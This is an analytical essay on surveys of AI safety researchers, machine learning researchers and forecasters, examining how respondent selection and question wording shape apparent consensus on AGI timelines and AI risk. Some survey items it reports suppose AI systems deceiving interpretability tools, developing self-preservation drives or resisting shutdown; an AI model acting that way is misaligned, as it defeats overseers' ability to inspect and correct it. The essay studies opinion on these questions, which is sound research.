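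The writers agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until something like strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. They expected AI to master most existing benchmarks soon, though it might still fail at mundane tasks. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should be more open about what they build. They also wanted governments to understand the industry well enough to notice if a company's AI began to improve itself rapidly in secret.

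The writers presented the overlap as greater than readers might expect, but it is harder to say whether it surprised them, because they did not publish predictions of each other's answers. Some of the agreement was also easy to reach. Both camps could accept that strong AGI would be abnormal because they could still disagree about whether it would come soon. The concerned and skeptic groups had agreed in much the same way about harm over a thousand years, once they no longer had to say when it would come.

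## How the choice of respondents shapes what looks shared

The Forecasting Research Institute and *Asterisk* both deliberately brought opponents together. Most people who survey AI safety researchers don't, for a sensible reason. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a study based on 17 interviews, points out that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and shared offices. Anyone who wants to know what the field takes for granted therefore has to ask the people who take part in those conversations.

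People who work together often think alike, so a survey drawn largely from one workplace may find a strong consensus that researchers elsewhere don't share. This is a selection effect, a distortion that comes from who was invited or who chose to respond. It is a particular problem when looking for shared assumptions, because an assumption is shared within a particular group, and researchers in one office may all accept a premise that those in another strongly dispute.

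### What 59 summit attendees thought

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in work on existential risk. Before the 2026 summit, the organizers surveyed attendees about the size of the risk, the arrival of AGI, and how the community should spend its resources. They published only the answers of the 59 people who consented, and acknowledged that this added to the bias from the guest list.

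| Question, February 2026 | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI is 50% likely | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year by which AGI is 25% likely (48 answers) | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |

The organizers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used it that way. Their risk question did not mention AI, so the answers cover risks from any source, including nuclear war. Respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One excluded futures in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which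 they thought might not make the future bad.

The attendees disagreed widely about the risk from AI but much less about when AGI would arrive. All of them gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2045, and none put the risk below 5 percent. In 2023 the median skeptic in the Institute's study had put the risk at 0.12 percent, though that study defined catastrophe much more narrowly.

"AGI is more likely than not by 2045" is therefore a good candidate for a shared assumption among these 59 people. But one reader of the results noted that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders, and that people who worry about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit. The organizers similarly noted that the people who gave the risk estimates had probably already decided that these dangers deserved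 their attention. Surveys of AI researchers in general have found a much wider spread of dates for AGI.

The organizers also asked whether the community should put more or less effort into various risks, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). The strongest consensus was for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent authoritarian state. Its average score was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents chose "more" or "much more". "Better futures" work, which aims to make the long-term future go well, scored +0.51.

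Takeover by misaligned AI, the danger at the center of Carlsmith's argument, scored −0.14, a slight lean towards less effort. The organizers called this perhaps the most surprising result for such an audience. The lean came almost entirely from people whose median date for AGI was after 2032, while those with earlier dates leaned towards more effort. The average describes neither group well. If all 59 people answered the question, their scores added up to −8, so just nine more attendees answering "more" would have made the average positive, whereas reversing the result on human takeover would have taken 47 more answering "less".

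Some of the "broad consensus" that the organizers reported came from sources other than the survey. For example, they wrote that attendees broadly agreed that a shortage of talent, rather than money, was holding the field back. That may well be true, but they based it on memos that attendees had written and shared at the summit, and they gave no count of how many people agreed. The memo writers were a selection from the attendees, who were themselves selected from the field.

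### Selected or persuaded

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected to the results in a comment. He said the organizers had chosen attendees partly because they agreed with a particular group of ideas, and had then given them memos in which some of the most central proponents argued for those ideas. The organizers then polled the attendees, he said, and presented the result as agreement among leaders of the field. He found the survey useful in some ways but thought it mostly amplified voices that were already prominent. He noted that several widely read memos had promoted work on AI-enabled human takeover, the cause that ranked highest in the survey.

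An organizer replied that the first half of this was fair for an event about existential risk. The agenda did include talks on human takeover, some of the most popular memos stressed it, and some people took the survey after reading them. But the organizer thought the effect was smaller than Kulveit suggested. The summit's staff highlighted certain memos only at the start, and soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes. Memos calling for more attention to the risks of aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its owners want, received many votes, while some of the staff's own picks received fewer. Many attendees would have thought about these issues long before the summit. The organizer also thought many had probably completed the survey before reading the memos, but did not have the full data.

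The reply is a reasonable answer to the charge that the memos persuaded people, but it makes the other charge harder to dismiss. If attendees already favored work on human takeover when they arrived, who was invited explains their agreement better than what they read. The votes for the memos also fit this explanation, since people tend to vote for what they already believe.

If the organizers recorded when each person answered, they could test the effect of the memos by comparing people who responded before the memos appeared with those who responded afterwards. If both groups scored human takeover at about +0.8, the memos probably made little difference. If the early group scored it at +0.3 and the late group at +1.2, Kulveit would have a strong case, although late respondents might also differ from early ones in other ways. This comparison could not measure the effect of the invitations,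 because the people who were not invited gave no answers.

Kulveit also doubted that the scores meant what they seemed to. The organizers had asked how the community should change its spending "on the current margin". He guessed that some respondents wanted more spending on everything and voted that way, while others assumed a fixed budget and felt they had to vote for less of something. Someone who assumed a fixed budget could think misaligned takeover was the worst danger and still vote for less work on it, because it already received the most. One respondent told the organizers that all the issues deserved much more support, and that their own answers mainly reflected which issues seemed most neglected. The score of −0.14 is therefore poor evidence that attendees had stopped worrying about misaligned AI.

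### Thirty percent of the field

Kulveit described the invited group by the names of Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley, and Trajan House, an Oxford office building where effective altruist organizations have worked. He guessed that this group accounted for about 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

His guess can be used to see how much the views of everyone else might matter. In the survey, 43 of 59 people, or 73 percent, wanted more effort on AI-enabled human takeover. Suppose that the attendees speak for 30 percent of the field, and that a share *s* of the remaining 70 percent agrees with them. Support in the whole field is then

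0.30 × 73% + 0.70 × *s*

| Support among everyone else | Support in the whole field |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 73% | 73% |
| 100% | 92% |

The summit's figure alone is consistent with support anywhere from 22 to 92 percent in the whole field. Inviting more people from the same group would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the people outside that group. The extremes are unlikely, but support among outsiders could plausibly be 40 percent, in which case the field would be evenly split despite the consensus at the summit.

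A broader survey would give a better picture of the field, but it could also hide an assumption that one group shares. Suppose that 95 percent of the Constellation and Trajan House group accepts some premise, along with 40 percent of everyone else. A perfect survey of the whole field would find that 56.5 percent accept it (0.30 × 95 + 0.70 × 40). The premise would look like an ordinary controversy, even though almost everyone in one influential group accepts it. Inviting everyone and reporting each group's answers separately would solve this problem, but it requires some agreement about what the groups are.

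Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI governance at OpenAI, listed five groups that he thought did not fit Kulveit's description of the attendees:

- people around MIRI;
- people around Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems;
- academic researchers in machine learning;
- people who study the social and political side of safety, or how many AI systems interact, among whom he counted himself and Kulveit;
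- people around Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, whom he described as more positive about racing to build AI.

Ngo did not claim that the summit had left out all five groups, and said he did not know exactly who had been invited. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented, which Ngo said he had expected. He was more concerned that the summit was too large, so that the survey averaged the opinions of a few leading thinkers with those of many people who were not leaders in the same sense. He suggested checking instead whether the guest list included the few people in each group who most strongly criticized the consensus, such as Yudkowsky for the MIRI group and Dan Hendrycks for the academics. He guessed that the summit would get a medium score on this check.

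Ngo's check would be particularly useful for finding shared assumptions. A strong critic's vote in a poll of 59 people hardly changes the average, but that critic may be the only respondent who can identify what the other 58 take for granted. The organizers would have to read the critic's comments as well as count the vote.

The commenter aog draws the boundaries differently. *aog's shortform* puts MIRI and Pause AI in one "scene" that expects disaster and wants to stop AI development, and Anthropic and Constellation in another that works on practical safety techniques. Ngo separates both pairs. If Anthropic belongs with Constellation, the summit's views represent a larger part of the field than they do on Ngo's list. So anyone who weights survey answers by group has to judge who thinks alike, which is part of what the survey was meant to find out.

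### A panel that cared about suffering

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) is a research group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. In July 2026, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh put 15 statements about alignment to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum (*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*). A panel of 14 researchers had already answered 14 of the statements in private. The public polls drew 1,444 votes in total, an average of about 96 per statement. The answer scale ran from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree).

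The panel and the public differed most over whether, at the margin, work on s-risks in AI (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than work on existential risks. The panel leaned towards agreement (+1.2) and the public towards disagreement (−1.2).

In a comment on the results, Howie Lempel suggested that the gap between experts and the public on s-risks may reflect who was on the panel rather than expert insight. By his count, about five of the 14 panelists worked primarily on animal welfare or digital sentience, another worked on astronomical suffering, and at least one more seemed unusually focused on suffering. He thought nobody would say that close to half of core alignment researchers worked on these subjects. CaML had mentioned the panel's interests in its caveats, but Lempel thought the wording was too mild and came too late, at the end of the post. CaML accepted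 the criticism and offered to make the point clear at the top, but defended choosing people who had thought deeply about the subject.

Lempel's count is enough to explain the whole gap. Suppose that seven of the panelists answered exactly like the public, with an average of −1.2. For the panel as a whole to average +1.2, the seven who worked on suffering would need an average of +3.6:

(7 × 3.6 + 7 × −1.2) ÷ 14 = +1.2

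That is high but quite possible on a scale that ends at +5. The panel was also more divided on this statement than on any other, as one would expect if it contained two camps. CaML could check this by publishing the average for each half of the panel.

Agreement between the panel and the public is more informative because CaML selected the two groups in different ways. Both rejected the statement that s-risk research was making good progress and was on track. Only 3 of 73 public voters agreed with it, none of them strongly. A panel full of people who care about s-risks had reason to rate the field's progress more favorably, so its agreement with the public is hard to explain by selection. The two groups still had some things in common, since the forum's readers are also an unrepresentative group, though CaML advertised the polls elsewhere too.

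For finding unexamined assumptions, the most interesting result concerns the tools that interpretability researchers use to look inside AI systems. Among the public, 84 percent agreed that deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behavior from these tools. The panel was close to evenly split, at +0.4. One panelist thought an AI would find it difficult to hide such behavior if its developers took reasonable precautions in training, and another said it would depend a lot on specifics. Perhaps the public had absorbed a premise that people who thought about it longer were less sure of. But few of the panelists specialized in interpretability, so they may just have had weaker views.

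### Words that people read differently

Choosing the right respondents doesn't help much if they interpret the same statement differently. The statement that divided the public most was that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. CaML concluded from the comments that people were probably making different comparisons. Those who agreed tended to mean that the subject gets too little attention for how much suffering is at stake, while those who disagreed tended to mean that it gets more attention in AI safety than from people in general. Both can be true, so two people who believed both could have chosen opposite ends of the scale.

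CaML also reported that respondents interpreted "suffering", "post-AGI" and "consciousness" in different ways. One commenter, Vasco, wrote that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. He thought "post-AGI" could describe a world that already exists or one that will never exist. Another reader changed an answer considerably after learning from a comment that CaML had meant something else.

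Brazilek and colleagues had asked readers to say if any question was ambiguous or contained a false assumption. Vasco raised both problems with a question about animal suffering. He holds that phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experience, does not exist, so he did not know what the question meant if "suffering" referred to an unpleasant feeling in that sense. Most people who answered the question probably assumed that such feelings exist and would have had no reason to say so.

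His case also shows how a survey can lose the people who could expose its assumptions. Vasco said he would have liked to take part in principle but did not know how to answer. If he had left the page without commenting, the votes would have come from people more comfortable with the questions, and the average would not have reflected his objection. The MTAIR team's median likewise did not reflect the views of reviewers who would not accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the argument.

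One reader of CaML's results argued that underlying assumptions become visible precisely where people disagree. The votes on neglect support this, because people explained their votes and showed that they were making different comparisons. On the statement with the most public agreement, that compassion should be among the characteristics alignment promotes in AI systems, 89 percent said yes but few gave a reason. The DeepMind team similarly left some of its most widely accepted arguments without comment. People explain their votes when they expect somebody to object, so a survey tends to collect the least reasoning about the premises its respondents share.

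CaML described the vote on compassion as broad support for its mission. That is fair, but the question did not involve a trade-off. One of the few who explained a "no" vote pointed out that compassion is poorly defined and could be more or less paternalistic. A follow-up question about whether an AI should ever override someone's wishes out of compassion would probably have divided the 89 percent who voted yes.

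### Two older surveys that found less agreement

People selected from a small community can still disagree. In 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 responded. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide 100 percent among five scenarios and an "other" category. The median was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five scenarios and 20 percent for "other".

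Respondents held strong and conflicting opinions despite these similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 percent or more. Seventy-seven percent of respondents gave at least one scenario 5 percent or less, and half gave at least two scenarios that little. Yet respondents reported low confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The format explains part of the contrast with the summit. Someone dividing 100 percent among scenarios has to take from one to give to another, while the summit's attendees could vote for more of everything. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also asked people to assume that a catastrophe had happened, so a person who thought the overall risk was 1 percent could give the same answers as one who thought it was 60 percent. The survey's results therefore depended less on how worried the invited researchers were,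 but could not show whether those researchers shared a reason to worry.

The survey's results did challenge an assumption that seemed common in the field's discussions. According to the survey's designers, most of those discussions were about powerful misaligned systems taking control of the future. Three of the five scenarios were of this kind, and the median respondent gave them a combined 50 percent. So a typical researcher in 2020 thought that if AI did cause a catastrophe, there was an even chance it would happen in a less discussed way. The "other" category scored higher than any named scenario, and most of the alternatives respondents described in comments had never appeared in public.

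This resembles the received wisdom that Bourget and Chalmers described. The survey found it because respondents could assign a percentage to scenarios other than the five published ones. Without that option, they would have had to divide the full 100 percent among those five, and the results would have made the literature look complete.

However, the definition of catastrophe was broader than it looked, covering any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this technically included a nuclear war that a well-designed AGI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. The designers had intended to include such cases, but agreed that they should have said so, because they could not tell how respondents had read the definition. Some of the 20 percent for "other" may depend on whether respondents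 counted such cases.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran the other survey in 2021. He sent it to about 117 people, and 44 responded. He contacted MIRI's research team and people who had recently left OpenAI directly (Bensinger 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety. The mean answer was about 30 percent and the median 20 percent. When he asked about the same loss because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, the mean was about 40 percent and the median 30 percent.

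A reader who kept a database of published risk estimates noticed that those in Bensinger's survey were notably higher than most others, including Carlsmith's, and wondered whether people with high estimates were overrepresented. The list of people invited gives some reason to suspect this. It included MIRI researchers, who were known for pessimism, and people who had left an AI company, who may have done so because they were worried about it. No respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation, though stating one was optional, so the survey data can't be used to identify the views of DeepMind researchers, eight of whom rated Yudkowsky's arguments a year later.

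Who chose to answer could have mattered as much as who received the survey. Before the results came out, Bensinger invited people to guess them in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*. One commenter tried to allow for the mix of respondents by starting from an estimate of about 50 percent for people at MIRI, but still guessed a mean of 14 percent for the first question, less than half the actual figure.

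That looks like a large mistake about the field, but it may not have been. Suppose that the 73 people who didn't respond would have given an average answer of 5 percent. The mean for everyone Bensinger contacted would then have been

(44 × 30% + 73 × 5%) ÷ 117 = 14%

The commenter could have been right about the whole group that received the survey and wrong only about those who answered it. There is no evidence that the 73 who didn't answer were optimistic enough to make that true, and if they were as worried as the respondents, their answers would have left the mean at 30 percent. Nonrespondents could also have differed from respondents in Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey, but this is less of a concern because more than half of the people they contacted responded.

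### Fifty practices and no rejections

In 2023 Jonas Schuett, who had worked on the survey of scenarios, and several colleagues listed 50 practices for companies trying to build AGI, such as having outsiders audit AI models. Fifty-one experts said how far they agreed that companies should follow each one, and on average they agreed with all 50.

The governance experts' agreement can help a government or company predict whether such experts will resist a practice, but it is much less useful for finding their assumptions. People who write a list of sensible practices naturally include ones they have heard other experts recommend, so some of the agreement came from how the list was chosen. The DeepMind team's agreement with some of Yudkowsky's arguments was more informative, because the team rejected others, which showed that the raters were willing to disagree. If the governance experts had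 rejected ten practices, readers could have seen where their agreement stopped.

An average can also be positive when many people have doubts. If 30 of the 51 experts somewhat agreed with a practice and 21 somewhat disagreed, the average would still be on the side of agreement. The experts also rated each of the 50 practices separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. Two experts with identical ratings could support all 50 but disagree about which five a company with limited staff should carry out.

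Even unanimous support for a practice would not show that experts share the same reasons for it. One expert may want outside audits because an AI might try to seize power, another because it might help someone make a weapon, and a third because companies tend to exaggerate how safe their products are. All three would give the same survey answer. Schuett and his colleagues could distinguish the first expert from the other two by asking respondents whether they would still support audits if they were certain that no AI would ever seek power. If most of the 51 experts said yes, we could infer almost nothing from their support for audits about whether they accept the argument that AI might take over.

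## What comparison with other AI researchers and other wordings shows

Schuett's follow-up question about audits would have tested a different wording on the same respondents. Researchers can also ask different people the same question. Either comparison can reveal a premise that everyone in a group accepts.

Of the 40 engineers at the night-watch company, 37 accepted the sentence about noticing a violation in time. Their manager could put the same sentence to 40 people who have worked nights in power-station control rooms. If only 9 agreed, her engineers would be relying on something that most people with relevant experience reject. She could also ask the engineers whether a person would notice a violation at four in the morning, after six hours in which nothing had happened. If only 15 agreed this time, many of them had probably been picturing an alert watcher when they first answered.

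Neither comparison would show who is right, and the control-room staff might have had a different kind of screen in mind. But the manager would know which premise to look into. Several surveys of AI researchers outside the safety field allow similar comparisons.

### Tools and agents

Severin Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, apparently in 2024, and published the results as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10 percent responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also supported his project.

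They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field found two clusters in the answers. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

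| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare that matters morally | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
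| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The last row of the table shows that the groups gave similar ratings to the statement closest to instrumental convergence, even though that idea is supposed to be one of the main ones separating safety researchers from everyone else. They differed far more about the off switch. Many academics may expect that an advanced AI would resist being turned off but that people would still manage to turn it off.

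The row on existing paradigms is a better example of a premise that comparison reveals. Safety researchers tended to think that today's methods could lead to AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The other two groups tended to disagree. A safety researcher who studies the internals of current models to prepare for AGI relies on this premise, and might never hear a colleague question it.

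However, the safety column probably represents only seven people. All nine averages that Field gives for safety researchers are whole numbers of sevenths, such as 9/7 and 25/7, which would be a strange coincidence with any other number of respondents. If so, the average of 9/7 means that none of the seven agreed with the statement about the off switch, but this is a small group, and most of them came through one fellowship.

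### Unfamiliar or unconvinced

Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety. One was scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Another was coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
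|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

The abstract overstates one result when it reports that only 21 percent had "heard of" instrumental convergence. According to the body of the paper, 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, about another 16 percent knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63 percent had heard the term.

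People who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 percent thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

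The data fit other explanations equally well. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry could come before the knowledge. The safety researchers also affect the comparison. Suppose 20 respondents knew about scalable oversight, and 3 of them thought the off switch would always work. If all seven safety researchers were among the 20, the 3 came from the other 13, which is 23 percent of them. The difference from respondents who didn't know about scalable oversight would be 18 percentage points instead of 26.

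A skeptic could also argue that the most concerned participants worry because they don't know enough about how AI works, since they were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts. Many AI researchers seem to think something similar about other people's worries. In AI Impacts' survey of October 2023, 55 percent of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

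Even the claim that AI researchers are unfamiliar with AI safety depends on how the survey defines it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a 2019 survey that defined AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Machine learning researchers reported moderate familiarity with it. A researcher who had spent years making image classifiers more reliable could truthfully report being familiar with AI safety in that survey while recognizing almost none of the terms in Field's.

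A survey can separate people who lack information from people who reject a premise by stating the premise in plain words and leaving out its name. Field's statement about self-preservation does this fairly well. Fifty-one percent agreed with it, although 63 percent did not know the term "instrumental convergence". If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 percent of them held something like the idea without knowing the term (51 + 63 − 100). The statement is an imperfect match for the term because it describes a drive that "spontaneously" emerges, while instrumental convergence involves a plan to stay switched on in order to finish a job, so someone could expect such a plan and still disagree with the statement.

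Another way to tell whether people lack information or are unconvinced is to explain the argument, check that they understood it, and ask again. If people unfamiliar with the argument then answered like those who already knew it, they had probably lacked information. If they still disagreed and could say which step they rejected, they were unconvinced. Field tried a short version by randomly giving each participant one of four readings, one of which was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. None of the readings had a clear effect. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each reading, and they spent less than five minutes on it, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

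The most useful respondents may be the 29 percent who knew about instrumental convergence and still expected AI to remain a tool. There were probably only five to seven of them, but we would learn more from their reasons than from another hundred ratings. One survey comment, "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal," looks like an informed objection of this kind. The respondent meant that a language model can have a broad understanding without any objectives, whereas Bostrom used "orthogonal" to argue that a brilliant machine could have almost any objective.

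### Every task and every job

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the largest series of surveys comparing different wordings. In October 2023 it received responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the project sent 19,874 invitations for that round and received 2,052 responses. It analyzed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

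Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible. AI Impacts defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when the "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what would be possible rather than what companies would adopt.

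Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every job better. The forecast date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in all four survey rounds it was more than 50 years later.

| Year of fieldwork | 50% chance of HLMI (every task) | 50% chance of full automation (every job) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
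| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts assigned the two questions at random, so the two groups should have had much the same views about AI, and most of the difference between their answers must come from the questions. The results don't show that anyone contradicted themselves, because different people answered each question.

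Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what causes it. They suggest that respondents may see the two events as less closely connected than the definitions imply. They also point to two differences in the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And before people gave a date for full automation, they had to consider four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated.

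Thinking of the last job could easily lead respondents to give a later date. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon or a priest has a hard case in mind, while someone who reads "every task" may picture things that computers already do fairly well. Or people may think a job is more than its tasks. A surgeon also has to notice what needs doing next, decide when to stop, and take responsibility for the result. Anyone who infers "AI can do all the jobs" from "AI can do all the tasks" assumes that these extra parts either are tasks themselves or don't matter.

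AI Impacts could test this by asking half of the HLMI group, before they give a date, to name the last task that machines will master. If their date moved from the 2040s to about 2100, the hard example would explain most of the gap. If it hardly moved, the idea that jobs are more than tasks would look more likely.

The assumption matters a great deal for forecasts of automation, but less for the argument about AI risk. Carlsmith's first premise requires AI to be better than people at tasks that bring power, and a system might be good enough at strategy and persuasion to be dangerous long before it could do a plumber's work. So different wording can move the forecast date by 69 years without showing that the danger is further away.

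The answers also depended on whether the survey asked for a year or a probability. Half of the 2023 respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. The others gave its probability at fixed times, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For the same definition of HLMI, the 50 percent point was 17 years away with the first format and 34 years away with the second. The well-known date of 2047 combines answers from both formats.

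### Asking about extinction in four ways

Grace and colleagues asked four questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction. Every participant received the question in the table's first row and one of the other three.

| Wording, October 2023 | Respondents who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Assuming HLMI will exist, the long-run effect on humanity is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 38% |
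| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so answers to the question about control should have been lower than answers to the general one, but they were four points higher. The difference could be chance, or naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

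Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to this whole group of questions and declined to take the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) reports that he thought asking about extinction at all promoted the idea that AI might cause it. He also objected that for some questions respondents had to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts.

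The second objection is reasonable, but the table shows little sign that the assumption inflated the answers. The only question that included the assumption had the lowest share of worried respondents. On that question, respondents also had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, so they could assign probability to other outcomes.

The first objection is harder to answer, because all four questions mention extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace argues that the headline figure is robust. The median was 5 or 10 percent on all four wordings, and it was still 5 percent among people who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the result did not come from a group of respondents who were already very worried about AI. It also makes the basis for the 5 percent unclear,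 because people who had thought so little about the subject can't all have worked through an argument like Carlsmith's. Some may have chosen a small round number for something they couldn't rule out.

Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open question. By contrast, in December 2024, AI Impacts' respondents gave extinction or similar disempowerment a median probability of 10 percent on the general wording, up from 5 percent the year before. Portfolio points out that both results can be true, since a person can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about other things. But only the open question shows what researchers bring up themselves. The study that used it appears to be one whose methods Grace criticizes in the FAQ, partly because only 4 percent of the people contacted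 responded.

### The venues that AI Impacts left out

AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues to six in 2023, but Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that it still left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI. She had received an invitation and ignored it, as she usually does with requests from strangers. She suspected that people who get less email, or who are more eager to be heard, were more likely to answer.

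Grace's replies in the article deal with other charges. She said that at least one survey should ask about existential risk, and that her colleagues' views on AI were more varied than people think. AI Impacts comes closest to explaining its choice of venues in the FAQ, where it says that writing to every author it can reach at a fixed set of top venues is more transparent than judging who counts as an expert. That is a fair answer to the charge of picking friendly respondents, but it doesn't explain why these six venues, which the 2024 round also used, are the right ones.

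Survey respondents from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, so the results don't seem very sensitive to the choice of venues. But all six venues publish mainly technical research, so agreement among their respondents can't show what people at FAccT would say.

Including ethics researchers wouldn't have changed the overall result much either. If 300 of them had joined the 2,778 respondents and none had given extinction at least a 10 percent chance, the share doing so on the general wording would have dropped only from 47 to about 42 percent. Their answers would be more useful in a separate column, because they might reject a premise that both safety researchers and machine learning researchers accept. That premise could be that the effects of AI depend mainly on how capable the systems become, rather than on who owns them and whom they are used on.

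### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026. Some concern METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

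| Median forecast, April–May 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in which AI reaches 80% success on eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did. Superforecasters had made up most of the skeptic group in the Institute's 2023 study, and these forecasts suggest that their low estimates of risk don't depend on expecting slow progress in software. All three groups gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026 and then diverged, so they roughly agreed about the present trend but not about how long it would last.

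The experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The attendees of the 2026 summit had said 2033. The difference of 14 to 17 years could reflect what safety leaders take for granted, but it could also reflect different definitions of AGI. The Institute's AGI has to do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The summit's has to do more than 90 percent of all jobs better and more cheaply than people. The Institute's definition excludes mainly physical jobs but allows no exceptions among the rest, so it isn't obvious which definition would be met first. Asking both groups about both definitions would make it much easier to see how their beliefs differ.

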